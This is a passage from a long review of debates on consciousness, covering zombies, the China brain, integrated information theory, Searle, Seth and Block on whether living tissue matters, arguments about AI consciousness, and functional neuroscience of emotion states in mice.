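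Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, answers that Dennett's vitalist is imaginary. Real vitalists doubted that a merely physical system could grow, adapt and reproduce, but they agreed that these functions were what needed explaining, and they dropped the vital force once biologists had found the mechanisms. Broad, for instance, was a vitalist who took "being alive" to mean behaving in certain ways but thought consciousness was different. Physicists who explained heat and light left out only how warmth feels and how light looks. They could postpone those questions because they were studying heat and light, but a scientist who studies experience can't, because experience is what they are trying to explain.

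This answer defeats the comparison with vitalism. The history of vitalism shows that people have underestimated what mechanisms can do, but Chalmers already grants that mechanisms can perform every function of the brain. To refute premise 2, Dennett needs a direct argument that functions are all there is to explain. He has offered one based on examining his own experience. He finds only reactions and abilities there, and says that nothing is left once the functions are subtracted. Chalmers replies with a borrowed comparison to colour. Perhaps nothing worth calling a colour remains without hue, but brightness and saturation are still part of colour.

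Chalmers concedes that his own arguments also assume what Dennett denies, that people are conscious in a sense that goes beyond functions. He thinks the burden of proof falls on Dennett because most people find that assumption obvious. Illusionists accept that it seems obvious and try to explain why, so premise 2 is only as secure as people's confidence in how their own experience seems to them.

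### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that has no experience. A zombie that picked up the hot pan would drop it, say "that hurt" and run its hand under the tap, but nothing would hurt. Chalmers doubts that zombies could exist under the actual laws of nature. He argues only from the fact that people can conceive of them:

1. People can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
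2. If people can conceive of zombies without contradiction, then zombies are possible, perhaps in a universe with different laws.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is something beyond the physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

Saul Kripke supported the third premise by arguing that if God could have created all the matter in the universe without consciousness, then God had to do more work to add it. A zombie also has all the functional states of the person it duplicates, so if the argument works, consciousness is not functional either.

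Dennett disputes premise 1. He thinks people who claim to imagine a zombie have not imagined it in enough detail, since it would have to recall its burns, dread the dentist and write papers about the hard problem. People can be wrong about what they are able to conceive, as when someone thinks there could be a largest prime number until a proof shows that the idea contradicts itself. But nobody has produced a similar proof about zombies. Lewis's functional definition of pain would rule them out, but the dispute is over whether such a definition captures what people mean by "pain".

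Other materialists accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. They say that people can conceive that water is not H2O, although it could not have been anything else. Chalmers replies that these people have conceived of something possible and misdescribed it. These people are imagining a world in which some other clear liquid fills the oceans, and that liquid is not water. The same explanation does not work for pain, because a state that felt exactly like pain would be pain.

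Even so, premise 2 looks weaker than premise 1. If people have two unconnected concepts for one brain state, they can always apply one concept to the state while denying that the other applies. They would then find zombies conceivable whether or not zombies were possible, so being able to conceive of them would be poor evidence about what consciousness is.

### A nation in place of a brain

Functionalists say that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of. In 1978, Block applied this claim to a system made of people. He imagined giving each person in China a two-way radio and simple instructions. Each person would do the work of a neuron, signaling certain others after receiving signals from enough of the right people. Radio links would connect the population to an artificial body, which would supply the inputs and carry out the resulting movements.

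1. A nation organised in this way could have the same functional states as a person in pain.
2. If functionalism is true, the nation as a whole would then be in pain.
3. The nation as a whole would not be in pain.
4. So functionalism is false.

A practical objection to premise 1 is that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and China has only about 1.4 billion people, so each person would have to stand in for about sixty neurons. They would also work far too slowly to guide a hand away from a hot pan. But these limits apply to actual people and radios, and a philosopher can imagine a larger and faster population.

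Putnam had tried to rule out such cases by stipulating that a creature capable of pain cannot have parts that are capable of pain. This would exclude the nation and protect functionalism against premise 2. Block answered with a story about tiny aliens who build spaceships that behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. A traveller who ate food made of these ships would eventually have a body made of them too. It would be strange if she stopped feeling pain because the aliens inside the ships could feel it, so Putnam's rule seems arbitrary.

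The best reply is to deny premise 3, as Dennett does. The nation seems unlikely to feel anything because we picture a crowd of people with radios, each following dull instructions. A brain pictured at the same scale seems no more likely to feel anything, since we would see only cells passing chemicals to one another. If that picture of the brain is misleading, the picture of the nation may be too. This reply weakens Block's evidence but gives no positive reason to think that the nation would be in pain.

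Chalmers agrees with Dennett about such cases. He thinks that any system with the same detailed functional organisation as a conscious brain would have the same experiences, and he supports this with a thought experiment in which neurons are gradually replaced. But he thinks experience is distinct from function and that a law of nature connects the two. A person can therefore reject functionalism as an account of what consciousness *is* and still use functional organisation to judge where it occurs.

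### Goff and Veit in 2026

The philosopher Philip Goff, a panpsychist, thinks that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. In *Will Science Ever Explain Consciousness?*, he argues that physical science explains what things do, such as why water is rigid when frozen and flows when it melts. When he asks why his wife feels pain, he says, he is not asking why she or any part of her behaves in a certain way. Goff grants that science has been enormously successful, but says that expecting it to answer this question is like expecting telescopes to be brilliant at pure mathematics because they are so good for looking at stars.

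The philosopher Walter Veit published a reply in February 2026, and he and Goff argued in the comments for five days. Veit (2026) collected the exchange in *My Debate With Philip Goff* on 2 December and concluded that it had no real winner. It began with a version of the Mary thought experiment, in which Goff asked whether a neuroscientist blind from birth could ever know what it is like to see red. Veit answered that she could learn *something* about it, just as Donald Griffin and other bat researchers understand what it is like to be a bat much better than most people do. Goff agreed that she could learn a lot about the quantitative structure of colour experience, but asked whether she would know the qualitative character of red.

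Nagel had already allowed that people can form a schematic idea of a bat's experience from its behaviour and anatomy. Veit's answer narrows the disagreement by suggesting that research can supply much of the missing detail, though it does not show that research can supply all of it.

Veit's main argument is a dilemma. If science describes only what things do, and an explanation must reveal what they are in themselves, then science has not explained water or lightning either, and consciousness is not a special case. If science has explained the nature of water, then it can sometimes explain what things are in themselves, and Goff needs another reason to say it cannot do so for consciousness. Goff's reason is that people know their feelings from the inside, but nobody knows water that way. He told Veit that he does not think this knowledge is infallible or that it reveals the nature of consciousness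 in every creature. His argument, like Jackson's, therefore depends on whether having an experience gives a person knowledge of a further fact.

Veit also thinks that evolution explains why some things feel bad, and he defends his evolutionary account against four critics, including Frankish, in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness* (Veit, 2025). In the February essay, he wrote that why things feel bad is ultimately a question about how such experiences helped living things survive. A commenter objected that this explains the historical origins of a feeling but takes the feeling itself for granted. The objection is fair but limited. Natural selection can explain why animals that hurt when burned left more offspring, provided that hurting changed what they did, but an opponent will ask why a state with that effect should feel like anything.

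### A theory that starts from experience

Some neuroscientists agree with Nagel and Chalmers that functions are the wrong place to start, but still hope to explain experience scientifically. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) defend integrated information theory, which their co-author Giulio Tononi devised. They say that cognitive scientists have learned a great deal about attention, memory and language but study "the functions and objective manifestations of the mind, rather than consciousness itself". In their view, researchers have wrongly inferred that because scientific explanations must be objective, the things they explain must be objective too.

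Ellia and colleagues ask readers to imagine a large dark screen on which dozens of dashed ovals flash at once. The viewer can say that there were ovals all over the screen, but not where each one was or which ones overlapped. A researcher who relies on her reports will conclude that she experienced a few ovals and a general impression. Ellia and colleagues argue that she cannot see two ovals as some distance apart without also experiencing the stretch of screen between them, so her experience has far more structure than she can report. The example is less decisive than they suggest, because a brain might represent a distance without representing every point along it.

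The theory begins with five properties that, according to its proponents, introspection finds in every experience. An experience exists for the person who has it, has related parts, is specific, is unified and has definite borders. The viewer, for instance, has one view of the screen rather than separate experiences of its left and right halves, and her view does not include what is behind her head. Proponents then look for a physical system whose causal powers have matching properties, and they identify the experience with the complete pattern of causes and effects within that system.

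To work out this pattern, researchers would have to manipulate and observe every group of neurons in the system to find out how it and the rest of the system affect each other. They could then calculate Φ (phi), which measures how far the system is a single whole. Φ is roughly the causal power the system would lose if it were cut where the cut did the least damage. If eight units form four separate pairs, a cut between pairs destroys nothing, so the eight together have a Φ of zero. Eight richly interconnected units have a Φ above zero because any cut destroys some of their causal power.

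The calculation soon becomes impossible as units are added, because a system of *n* units contains 2^*n* − 1 groups. Eight units form 255 groups, and the 302 neurons of a small roundworm form about 8 × 10^90. Researchers therefore use rough substitutes, such as an index of how varied and unified the brain's response to a disturbance is.

The results so far broadly fit the theory. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex but contributes little or nothing to consciousness, and its modular, mostly one-way wiring should give it a low Φ. The capacity for integration also breaks down in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, and recovers when consciousness returns. But a functionalist could expect the same, since a brain whose regions have stopped communicating cannot make information widely available.

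The theory's account of space makes more distinctive predictions. Much of the visual cortex is a grid in which each neuron connects to its neighbours. Ellia and colleagues argue that the causes and effects within such a grid match the way space feels extended, with regions that overlap and contain one another. Silent neurons contribute as long as they can fire. Altering the connections should therefore warp a person's experience of space even if neural activity stays the same. Ellia and colleagues also simulated two networks that could fix their gaze on a target, but only one had the sideways connections of a grid. According to the theory, both networks perform the same function, but only the grid could support an experience of space.

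### Could anyone test it?

IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025) that integrated information theory is unscientific because nobody can test its core claims, even in principle. About a hundred researchers signed the article, including Dennett and Frankish, but also scientists and philosophers who want to study consciousness under that name, such as Michel, Cleeremans and Owen.

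Several of the signatories had earlier set out one reason for the charge, known as the unfolding argument. A simple circuit for tracking whether a light has flashed an odd or even number of times uses a loop, so that its last state helps determine its next one. An engineer could get the same answers for up to ten flashes without a loop, by giving each flash its own layer of units. Mathematically, one can replace any looped network in this way for a limited period. But the theory assigns a Φ of zero to a system whose signals travel only one way. It therefore implies that a one-way duplicate of a human brain could say and do everything the person does for years and experience nothing. Experimenters learn about experience from what people say and do, so no experiment could show that the theory is right about the duplicate.

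Tononi and colleagues answered in the same journal. They described the dispute as a clash between an approach that starts from functions and one that starts from consciousness, and said that the accusation reflected a crisis in the first. Supporters of the theory have long argued that it should be tested on the human brain, where people can compare its predictions with their own experience. If it succeeds there, scientists could extend it to cases in which reports are missing or misleading. Ellia and colleagues argue that reports deserve trust only because people have experiences to report, and they call it absurd to reason, "I say it, so I must be seeing it."

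Both sides are partly right. The theory is partly testable, because its prediction about altered connections could fail. But if the prediction held, it would show that grids matter to people's experience of space, not whether that experience *is* a pattern of causes or merely accompanies one. No one has proposed an experiment to decide that. Functionalists have the same problem with their claim that the one-way duplicate would be conscious, because it would give the same reports if it were not.

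### What the arguments mean for the laboratory

Someone could accept every argument from Nagel's to Block's and still doubt that neuroscientists need the word "consciousness". The zombie argument even gives some support to dropping the word. A zombie world would contain the same neurons, experiments and results as the actual one. If such a world is possible, everything neuroscientists can record has a complete physical explanation that doesn't refer to experience. A discourse eliminativist could agree that this explanation leaves something out and say that what is missing is a matter for philosophers.

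The word "consciousness" has a clearer use if scientists should study experience, as Chalmers and Goff both think. Goff wants them to establish which kinds of experience go with which kinds of brain activity, though he thinks they cannot explain why. They could not state such a finding without some word for experience. The two-concepts view also requires such a word, because its supporters expect scientists to match experiences with brain states before discovering that an experience is a brain state. Goff adds in Scientific American that physicists infer unobservable particles to explain what they observe, whereas nobody can look into a brain and see the feelings that a science of consciousness is meant to explain.

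Irvine's proposal to speak of reports instead of consciousness would work for many experiments on healthy adults. It works less well for patients who cannot respond, such as those Owen scanned, because researchers must ask about the state that a report would normally be evidence of. Ellia and colleagues point out that doctors need to know whether such a patient feels anything. This is the strongest reason here for keeping a word like "consciousness". It doesn't depend on the hard problem, because a functionalist who asks whether the patient is in the functional state of pain is also asking whether the patient is in pain.

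## Whether living tissue matters as well as function

Some critics of functionalism think it leaves out something biological. They hold that a machine might perform every function of a mind and still feel nothing, because it has the wrong material or the wrong underlying mechanisms. If they are right, neuroscientists could explain experience, but only by studying the physical processes that carry out mental functions as well as the functions themselves.

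### Searle and the Chinese room

John Searle called his version of this position biological naturalism. He held that processes in neurons cause every mental state, from an itch to an abstract thought. He also held that these states are features of the brain as a whole, much as liquidity is a feature of water but not of its individual molecules. But he denied that scientists can reduce a pain to something observable from outside, because a pain exists only for the person who has it.

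In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle rejected the idea that running the right computer program is enough for having a mind. He imagined himself alone in a room, following a program's instructions for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. The characters he sends back make sense, so the people outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese. Searle understands no Chinese, although he does everything a computer running the program would do. He concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese just by running the program.

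The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in the speaker's brain does. Chalmers (1995) takes a similar view of experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. If someone in a room reproduced the causal organisation of a whole brain by updating marks on paper, Chalmers would expect the resulting experiences to belong to the system, not to the person updating the marks. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't settle whether the system understands it.

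Searle later argued that no physical fact determines which program a machine is running. The same changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for stock-market prices, depending on who interprets it, whereas pain does not depend on an observer's interpretation. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels depend on an observer but deny that causes do. An engineer decides that a high voltage counts as "1", but whether that voltage switches the next transistor does not depend on what anyone calls it. Their reply protects functionalism because functionalism defines mental states by real causes and effects.

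Searle thought that things other than brains could be conscious. He compared the brain to the heart, a biological machine that engineers have learned to replace with an artificial one. He thought an artificial brain would need whatever causal powers enable neurons to produce consciousness, but he admitted that nobody yet knows what these are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor complained that Searle never explained why biochemistry should matter.

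### Seth on keeping a body alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth tries to give such an explanation in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He uses "biological naturalism" to mean the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain predicts the signals and uses the errors to correct its guess. It also predicts signals from inside the body, but mainly to control the body's condition. A prediction can then work like the setting on a thermostat. If the signals show that blood pressure is lower than predicted, the brain can raise the pressure instead of revising the prediction.

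According to Seth, experiences differ in kind partly because the brain's predictions serve different purposes. In his view, the brain makes visual predictions to find out what is there, so people see objects laid out in space. Its predictions about the body help to keep the body alive, which is why emotions and moods feel good or bad.

A functionalist can agree with all of this, because regulating a body is a function. Seth then argues, more controversially, that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to separate what brains do from what they are. A neuron must continually maintain itself and replace its own parts while it sends signals, whereas a computer does not have to rebuild its chips while it runs a program. Sending signals may even be part of this maintenance. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that neurons sometimes fire to prevent harmful by-products of their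 metabolism from building up.

Seth also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing. A computer can simulate a rainstorm without anything getting wet. Simulating a brain would be enough to produce consciousness only if consciousness were a kind of computation, as adding numbers is. Seth thinks many researchers simply assume that it is.

Seth's evidence shows that signalling and self-maintenance are hard to separate in neurons, but not that experience depends on this connection. Liver cells also maintain themselves and help to regulate the body, and few people think livers are conscious. Seth leaves open what distinguishes conscious living things from others. He links cell maintenance to perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living systems resist disorder, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute its larger claims.

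Seth distinguishes a weak and a strong form of his view. In the weak form, consciousness requires functions that perhaps only living systems can perform, such as processes that depend on continuous electrical fields or very exact timing. In the strong form, consciousness depends on the living material itself. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, also describes a version of biological naturalism in which computers fall short because they cannot perform some necessary function. Functionalists could accept such a view, since it concerns what living tissue can do, but the strong form conflicts with functionalism.

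### Block on roles and realisers

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block suggests that computations in the brain are roles, and that consciousness may require the biological mechanisms that fill those roles. He calls these mechanisms "subcomputational".

An obvious objection is that the mechanisms may themselves be performing smaller computations. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post on the paper, reports Block's answer that anyone who keeps examining lower levels will eventually reach something that does not compute. This answer challenges the view that consciousness is computation, but it does not refute functionalism, because a chemical reaction that computes nothing still has causes and effects, which a functionalist could include in the functional role.

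Particular materials matter less to Block than to Seth. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed Block in January 2026, says Block would accept different chemicals if they produced the same physiology. Block told him that simple animals might have phenomenal consciousness with little cognition, while machines might have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. Someone who gives most weight to roles will find a fluent machine a better candidate for experience than a jellyfish, while someone who gives most weight to realisers may favour the jellyfish. Block's argument shows that favouring the jellyfish is coherent, but gives little evidence that it is correct.

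### The *Nature* article and Fleming's reply

In October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi brought these arguments together in *Nature*, in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*. They argued that intelligence is different from consciousness, that computation may not be enough for consciousness, and that several theories tie consciousness to its physical basis. They concluded that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not conscious.

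Seth, Block and Tononi disagree about what that basis is. Seth thinks it is life, and Block thinks it may be a certain kind of physiology. Tononi, the originator of integrated information theory, thinks it is a pattern of causes and effects that does not require living tissue. Their shared conclusion about silicon is therefore much weaker evidence that living tissue matters than it would be if they had all reached it for the same reason.

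The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) replied on 1 December in *Unconscious by default?*. He objects that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions", which covers every capacity that cognitive scientists can measure. Under that definition, a machine's capacities would count only as more intelligence, however closely they resembled those that accompany consciousness in people. He says this rules out conscious AI by argument rather than experiment. He adds that comparing conscious with unconscious processing has advanced research on human consciousness and drawn attention to functions such as making information widely available and monitoring one's own mental states.

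The charge is slightly too strong, because one thing can be evidence of another even when the two are defined separately. Seth accepts that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If so, some functions are evidence of consciousness, and anyone who discounts them in machines has to explain why they count in people and animals.

Fleming and the philosopher Nicholas Shea have also argued that it is arbitrary to suppose that only consciousness depends on biological detail, since planning and imagination might too. Seth agrees that some forms of intelligence may depend on living tissue. But he thinks intelligence differs from consciousness because it consists in doing things, so a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour can be intelligent. This reply assumes that consciousness does not consist in doing things, and functionalists reject that assumption.

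### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers argues that the material makes no difference as long as the brain's detailed functional organisation stays the same. He asks what would happen if surgeons gradually replaced a person's neurons with silicon chips:

1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The other neurons carry on as before.
2. They continue until the whole brain is silicon. Its organisation has not changed, so the person behaves the same way and gives the same reports at every stage.
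3. Suppose that the final system has no experience. Then experience either vanished suddenly at some point or faded gradually.
4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has such a sharp break.
5. If it faded, someone partway through has faint experiences but still describes them as vivid. This person is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels.
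6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the silicon system probably does have experiences.

Chalmers calls the person in the fifth step Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a dull pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a slight twinge. He can't discover the mistake, because his thinking works exactly as it did before the surgery.

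Searle thought that a patient like Joe might notice. He imagined someone who is going blind as silicon chips replace his neurons and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that the patient's horror would have to correspond to something in his brain. The remaining neurons behave as they would have anyway, and the chips only copy the neurons they replaced, so nothing in the brain could produce the new thought.

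Another reply is that people can be badly wrong about their experience. Some patients who have gone blind, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers points out that these patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Block objects that Chalmers's argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. If experience depends on tissue, then replacing the tissue changes the experience, and people don't always notice when their experience changes. They often miss large changes in a scene, for example.

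But people who miss such changes are usually attending to something else. Chalmers has a second thought experiment in which the person is paying attention. He also uses it to argue that the silicon system would have the same kind of experiences as the original person, and not merely some experiences. Suppose chips would make red things look blue. Surgeons install a silicon copy of part of a man's visual system next to the original, with a switch that connects one or the other. He stares at an apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. His experience alternates between red and blue, but he notices nothing, because noticing would require a change in function. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

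It is hard to believe that Joe, whose neurons have been partly replaced with silicon chips, could be badly wrong about his own experience, but mainly because attentive, rational people seem to be roughly right about theirs. All the evidence for that comes from people with living brains, so someone who thinks tissue matters can say that the rule fails when surgeons replace the tissue. Critics also ask why anyone who distrusts the fully silicon system when it reports vivid colours should trust Joe, who says the same things for the same functional reasons. Chalmers's argument shows that denying experience to the silicon system has a strange consequence, but he does not call it a proof.

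The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt the second step. Besides receiving and sending electrical signals, neurons release substances such as nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes and affects nearby cells, so a chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. If the chips could not copy such effects, the person's behaviour would change, and there would be less reason to expect experience to stay the same.

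Chalmers replies that his principle applies only to systems that have the same organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells are conscious, because the laws of nature may prevent other materials from having the right organisation. In that case, Chalmers could be right that organisation is what matters even if Seth is right that silicon will never be conscious.

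### What an experiment could show

If what the brain is made of matters to experience independently of its function, a complete functional account of the brain could omit a biological fact about experience, perhaps that only cells with a metabolism can have it. It is hard to see how anyone would discover the omission.

Imagine that surgeons replace the visual cortex on the right side of a woman's brain, which handles the left half of what she sees. She can now compare silicon vision with ordinary vision in a single moment, without relying on memory. If she says that the two halves look different, the chips have changed what she says, so they are not functional duplicates. If she says that they look the same, she has said what both sides expected. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only when it is more probable on the first, and here the probabilities are equal:

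- probability that she reports no difference, if only function matters = 1
- probability that she reports no difference, if tissue matters too = 1

Her report is equally likely under both views (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it should not change anyone's confidence in either. Chalmers thinks such a report would be hard to dispute, but it would persuade only those who already trust reports from a partly silicon brain.

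Neuroscientists can test the weaker claim that function and tissue are difficult to separate. Seth describes measures of whether a high-level description of a system is complete. For example, researchers could predict a network's next pattern of firing from its present one, then add information about each cell's energy supply. If the prediction improves, the pattern of firing alone does not completely describe how the network works. A properly working digital computer passes such a test by design, because its programs run the same way whatever its transistors are doing in detail. Seth suspects that brains would at least partly fail it. Neuroscientists would then have to include metabolism in their accounts, but those accounts would still be functional.

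The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and that electrical fields from mitochondria help to produce conscious states. Experiments could confirm that anaesthetics work this way. But patients under anaesthesia also stop responding and remembering, so the experiments would not show that mitochondria matter to experience apart from their effects on function.

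In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) concludes that scientists cannot currently say whether AI systems can be conscious, partly because they have no accepted theory of consciousness in humans. A better theory might help even without a decisive experiment. Seth hopes that biological properties will explain and predict features of experience so well that the connection between them stops seeming arbitrary. His most persuasive example so far is that emotions feel good or bad because they help keep the body alive. But that explanation depends on what emotions do, so a functionalist can accept it unchanged.

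## Emotion studied without feelings

Of all neuroscientists, those who study emotion have tried most openly to replace talk of experience with accounts of function. They can study how a mouse responds to a threat or a rival without first deciding whether mice feel anything, or whether feeling requires living tissue. According to *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, most researchers now accept that animals have emotions but disagree mainly about whether animals have feelings.

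Studying emotion without feelings makes sense only if an emotion can be something other than a feeling. An emotion state is a functional state, such as the one that organises an animal's responses to a threat. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion, such as the dread a person has when they hear footsteps behind them at night. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs wants scientists to explain the emotion state first and the feeling later. Joseph LeDoux, also a neuroscientist, wants them to keep words like "fear" for the feeling and find other names for everything else.

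### What alien scientists would find

Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, imagine skilled alien scientists who come to Earth with no concept of conscious experience and try to explain how people and animals behave. The aliens could explain a reflex by linking a stimulus directly to a movement, but to explain more complex behaviour they would have to posit internal states they cannot observe directly. Adolphs and Andler predict that one class of these states would appear in many species and roughly match what people call emotions, although the aliens might not divide it into fear, anger and sadness.

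The aliens would need internal states because many different events can set off the same emotion, and one emotion can lead to many kinds of behaviour. Suppose an animal faces ten kinds of threat and has ten ways of defending itself, any of which might suit any threat:

- links needed if each threat connects directly to each response = 10 × 10 = 100
- links needed if every threat and every response connects to one internal state = 10 + 10 = 20

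An animal with the internal state can also learn about an eleventh threat by adding a single link, which makes all ten responses available. Skinner's example of the glass of water had one cause and one effect, so the thirst between them seemed unnecessary to the explanation. An internal state that connects many causes to many effects is much harder to leave out.

Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, gives the example of an octopus, which inflates its body when it meets a threat. It shoots away and releases ink if the danger is close and severe, and may camouflage itself if it only expects danger. A mouse in similar situations darts into its burrow or freezes. The two animals' movements have little in common, but they depend on the threat in much the same way. A few neurons, or even one, can trigger a crayfish's escape. Adolphs does not count this response as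 a sign of emotion because it is all-or-nothing and closely tied to its stimulus.

The story of the aliens is a good argument for internal states, but a weaker one for the claim that the states people call emotions form a single class, since Adolphs and Andler allow that the aliens might use quite different categories. The aliens would also hear people say they feel afraid, and would eventually have to explain those reports.

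### Why leave feelings until later

Adolphs and Andler think feelings are probably an important part of emotion that science will have to explain, but they set them aside, or "bracket" them, for practical reasons. Researchers don't agree on how to explain consciousness, and they have learned a great deal about vision and memory without an explanation. This proposal is much milder than discourse eliminativism, because it applies to one stage of research and lets researchers use the word "feeling" again later.

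They also argue that feelings are a bad starting point. Pain and hunger, like fear, feel unpleasant and move people to act, so it is hard to say what about the feeling of fear makes it an emotion when hunger is not one. If fear counts as an emotion because it goes with certain causes and behaviour, then we are classifying it by those rather than by how it feels. A science that began with feelings would also have trouble including anyone who cannot describe them, such as infants, people who have lost their speech and all other animals.

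Adolphs and Andler consider the objection that vision is a poor comparison for emotion. Vision scientists mostly want to know what information people can use, which is access consciousness, whereas the way fear feels seems central to what people mean by "fear". They reply that research need not start with feelings just because people include them in the concept. This is a fair point about the order of research, but the approach has trouble with some feelings. Someone listening to music may feel awe without needing to do anything about it, and the state may have few of the features that Adolphs and Andler look for. They are inclined to say that such awe may not be a sign of an emotion state at all, but many people would conclude instead that the list of features was incomplete.

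In their version of functionalism, what a state is *for* depends on its history, in evolution or in the individual's life. They borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who pointed out that a chemical burn might look exactly like sunburn to a dermatologist, although only a burn caused by the sun is sunburn. By the same reasoning, a newly created molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person would at first have no emotions, even though it would tremble and say that it was afraid. On Lewis's definition, which requires only the right causes and effects, the duplicate could be afraid immediately. The disagreement makes no difference to experiments on ordinary animals, because they all have a history.

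### Four marks of an emotion state

Adolphs and the biologist David Anderson define an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system that gives rise to bodily, behavioural and cognitive responses. *Animal emotion* points out that they add the word "subjective" in brackets, because they do not expect every animal to have subjective responses. They identify emotion states by features that *Bridging the Gap* lists under the name "emotion primitives":

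- Valence: the state is positive or negative.
- Persistence: it outlasts whatever set it off.
- Generalisation: different stimuli can produce it, and it affects different kinds of behaviour.
- Scalability: as the state becomes more intense, the behaviour grows stronger or changes in kind.

Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues (2015), in *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state*, used these features to interpret an experiment on mice. The hypothalamus is a region deep in the brain that helps control behaviour such as mating and fighting. The researchers made certain neurons there sensitive to light and switched them on for ten seconds through an optical fibre. The mice froze within about half a second. After several seconds of freezing, roughly half of them burst into running and jumping at more than 30 centimetres per second. This required light about five times as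 intense as freezing did, so a stronger signal changed the kind of behaviour as well as its amount.

Kunwar and colleagues also found that mice learned to behave defensively in a place where the light had been on, and that destroying the neurons weakened their defences against several real threats. Textbooks had described the hypothalamus as a relay that acts on signals from another region, the amygdala. These results suggest that the hypothalamus helps produce the emotion state itself.

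No single feature is enough to identify an emotion state. The running total in the moving-dots task persists for a while and grows with the evidence, but nobody would call it an emotion. Hunger is unpleasant and can last for hours, but Adolphs excludes it, along with thirst and pain, because these states are not about something in the animal's surroundings, such as a predator. This distinction is reasonable, but he grants that it is partly a choice of labels.

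### Aggression that outlasts the fight

In a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus, stimulating certain neurons makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops it from fighting. Yet when researchers recorded from these neurons during real fights, they found surprisingly few that were active specifically during attacks. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for the explanation in the activity of the whole group. They reanalysed recordings from males whose cages an intruder had entered, and used a model that summarises many neurons as a few variables. The model estimates how quickly each variable fades:

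- activity after *t* seconds = starting activity × e^(−*t*/τ)

The time constant, τ, is the time the activity takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting level. One variable had a time constant of more than 50 seconds. After ten seconds, 82 per cent of the activity remains if τ is 50 seconds, but less than 1 per cent remains if τ is 2 seconds.

In six mice, this slow variable averaged 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 when it mounted the intruder to assert dominance and 0.82 when it attacked. An attack lasted about 5 seconds on average, but the phase of brain activity in which attacks were likely lasted about 80 seconds, so the neurons' activity did not simply reflect the movements of fighting. Across 14 mice, differences in the time constant accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in how much time they spent attacking.

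Nair and colleagues describe the activity as an approximate line attractor, which behaves like a ball in a long, nearly level gully. A push along the gully moves the ball to a new place, where it stays for some time, but after a push up the side it soon rolls back. When the experimenters replaced one intruder with another, the activity jumped and then returned to almost the same point in the gully. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that activity in this area can stay high for minutes after an intruder has gone, and that a mouse that soon meets a second intruder is quicker to attack and more likely to do so.

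These recordings could not show whether the neurons sustained the activity or followed signals from elsewhere. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating chosen neurons with a laser. The method requires the mouse's head to stay still, so the mouse cannot fight, but watching other mice fight produces much the same pattern of activity. After the other mice had left, the experimenters stimulated five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow variable, using two-second pulses with 20 seconds between them. Activity in the wider group climbed with successive pulses and stayed up between them, levelling off after the third. When they stimulated five neurons that contributed to a fast variable, the activity rose only briefly.

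The group of neurons can therefore maintain its own activity, at least in part. But the stimulation caused no obvious change in the mice's behavior, so the experiment does not show that moving the activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive. The experiment also did not test valence, and its result does not fully support the phrase "affective state" in the title.

Nair and colleagues also found the same dynamics in this part of the hypothalamus when males were mating, although fewer than 8 per cent of the contributing neurons were the same as in aggression. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports them in females, where they came and went with the reproductive cycle. Persistence and scaling seem to be common to several motivated states. To tell which state an animal is in, researchers still need to know what caused it and what the animal is now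 ready to do, as a functionalist would expect.

### Air puffs to the eye

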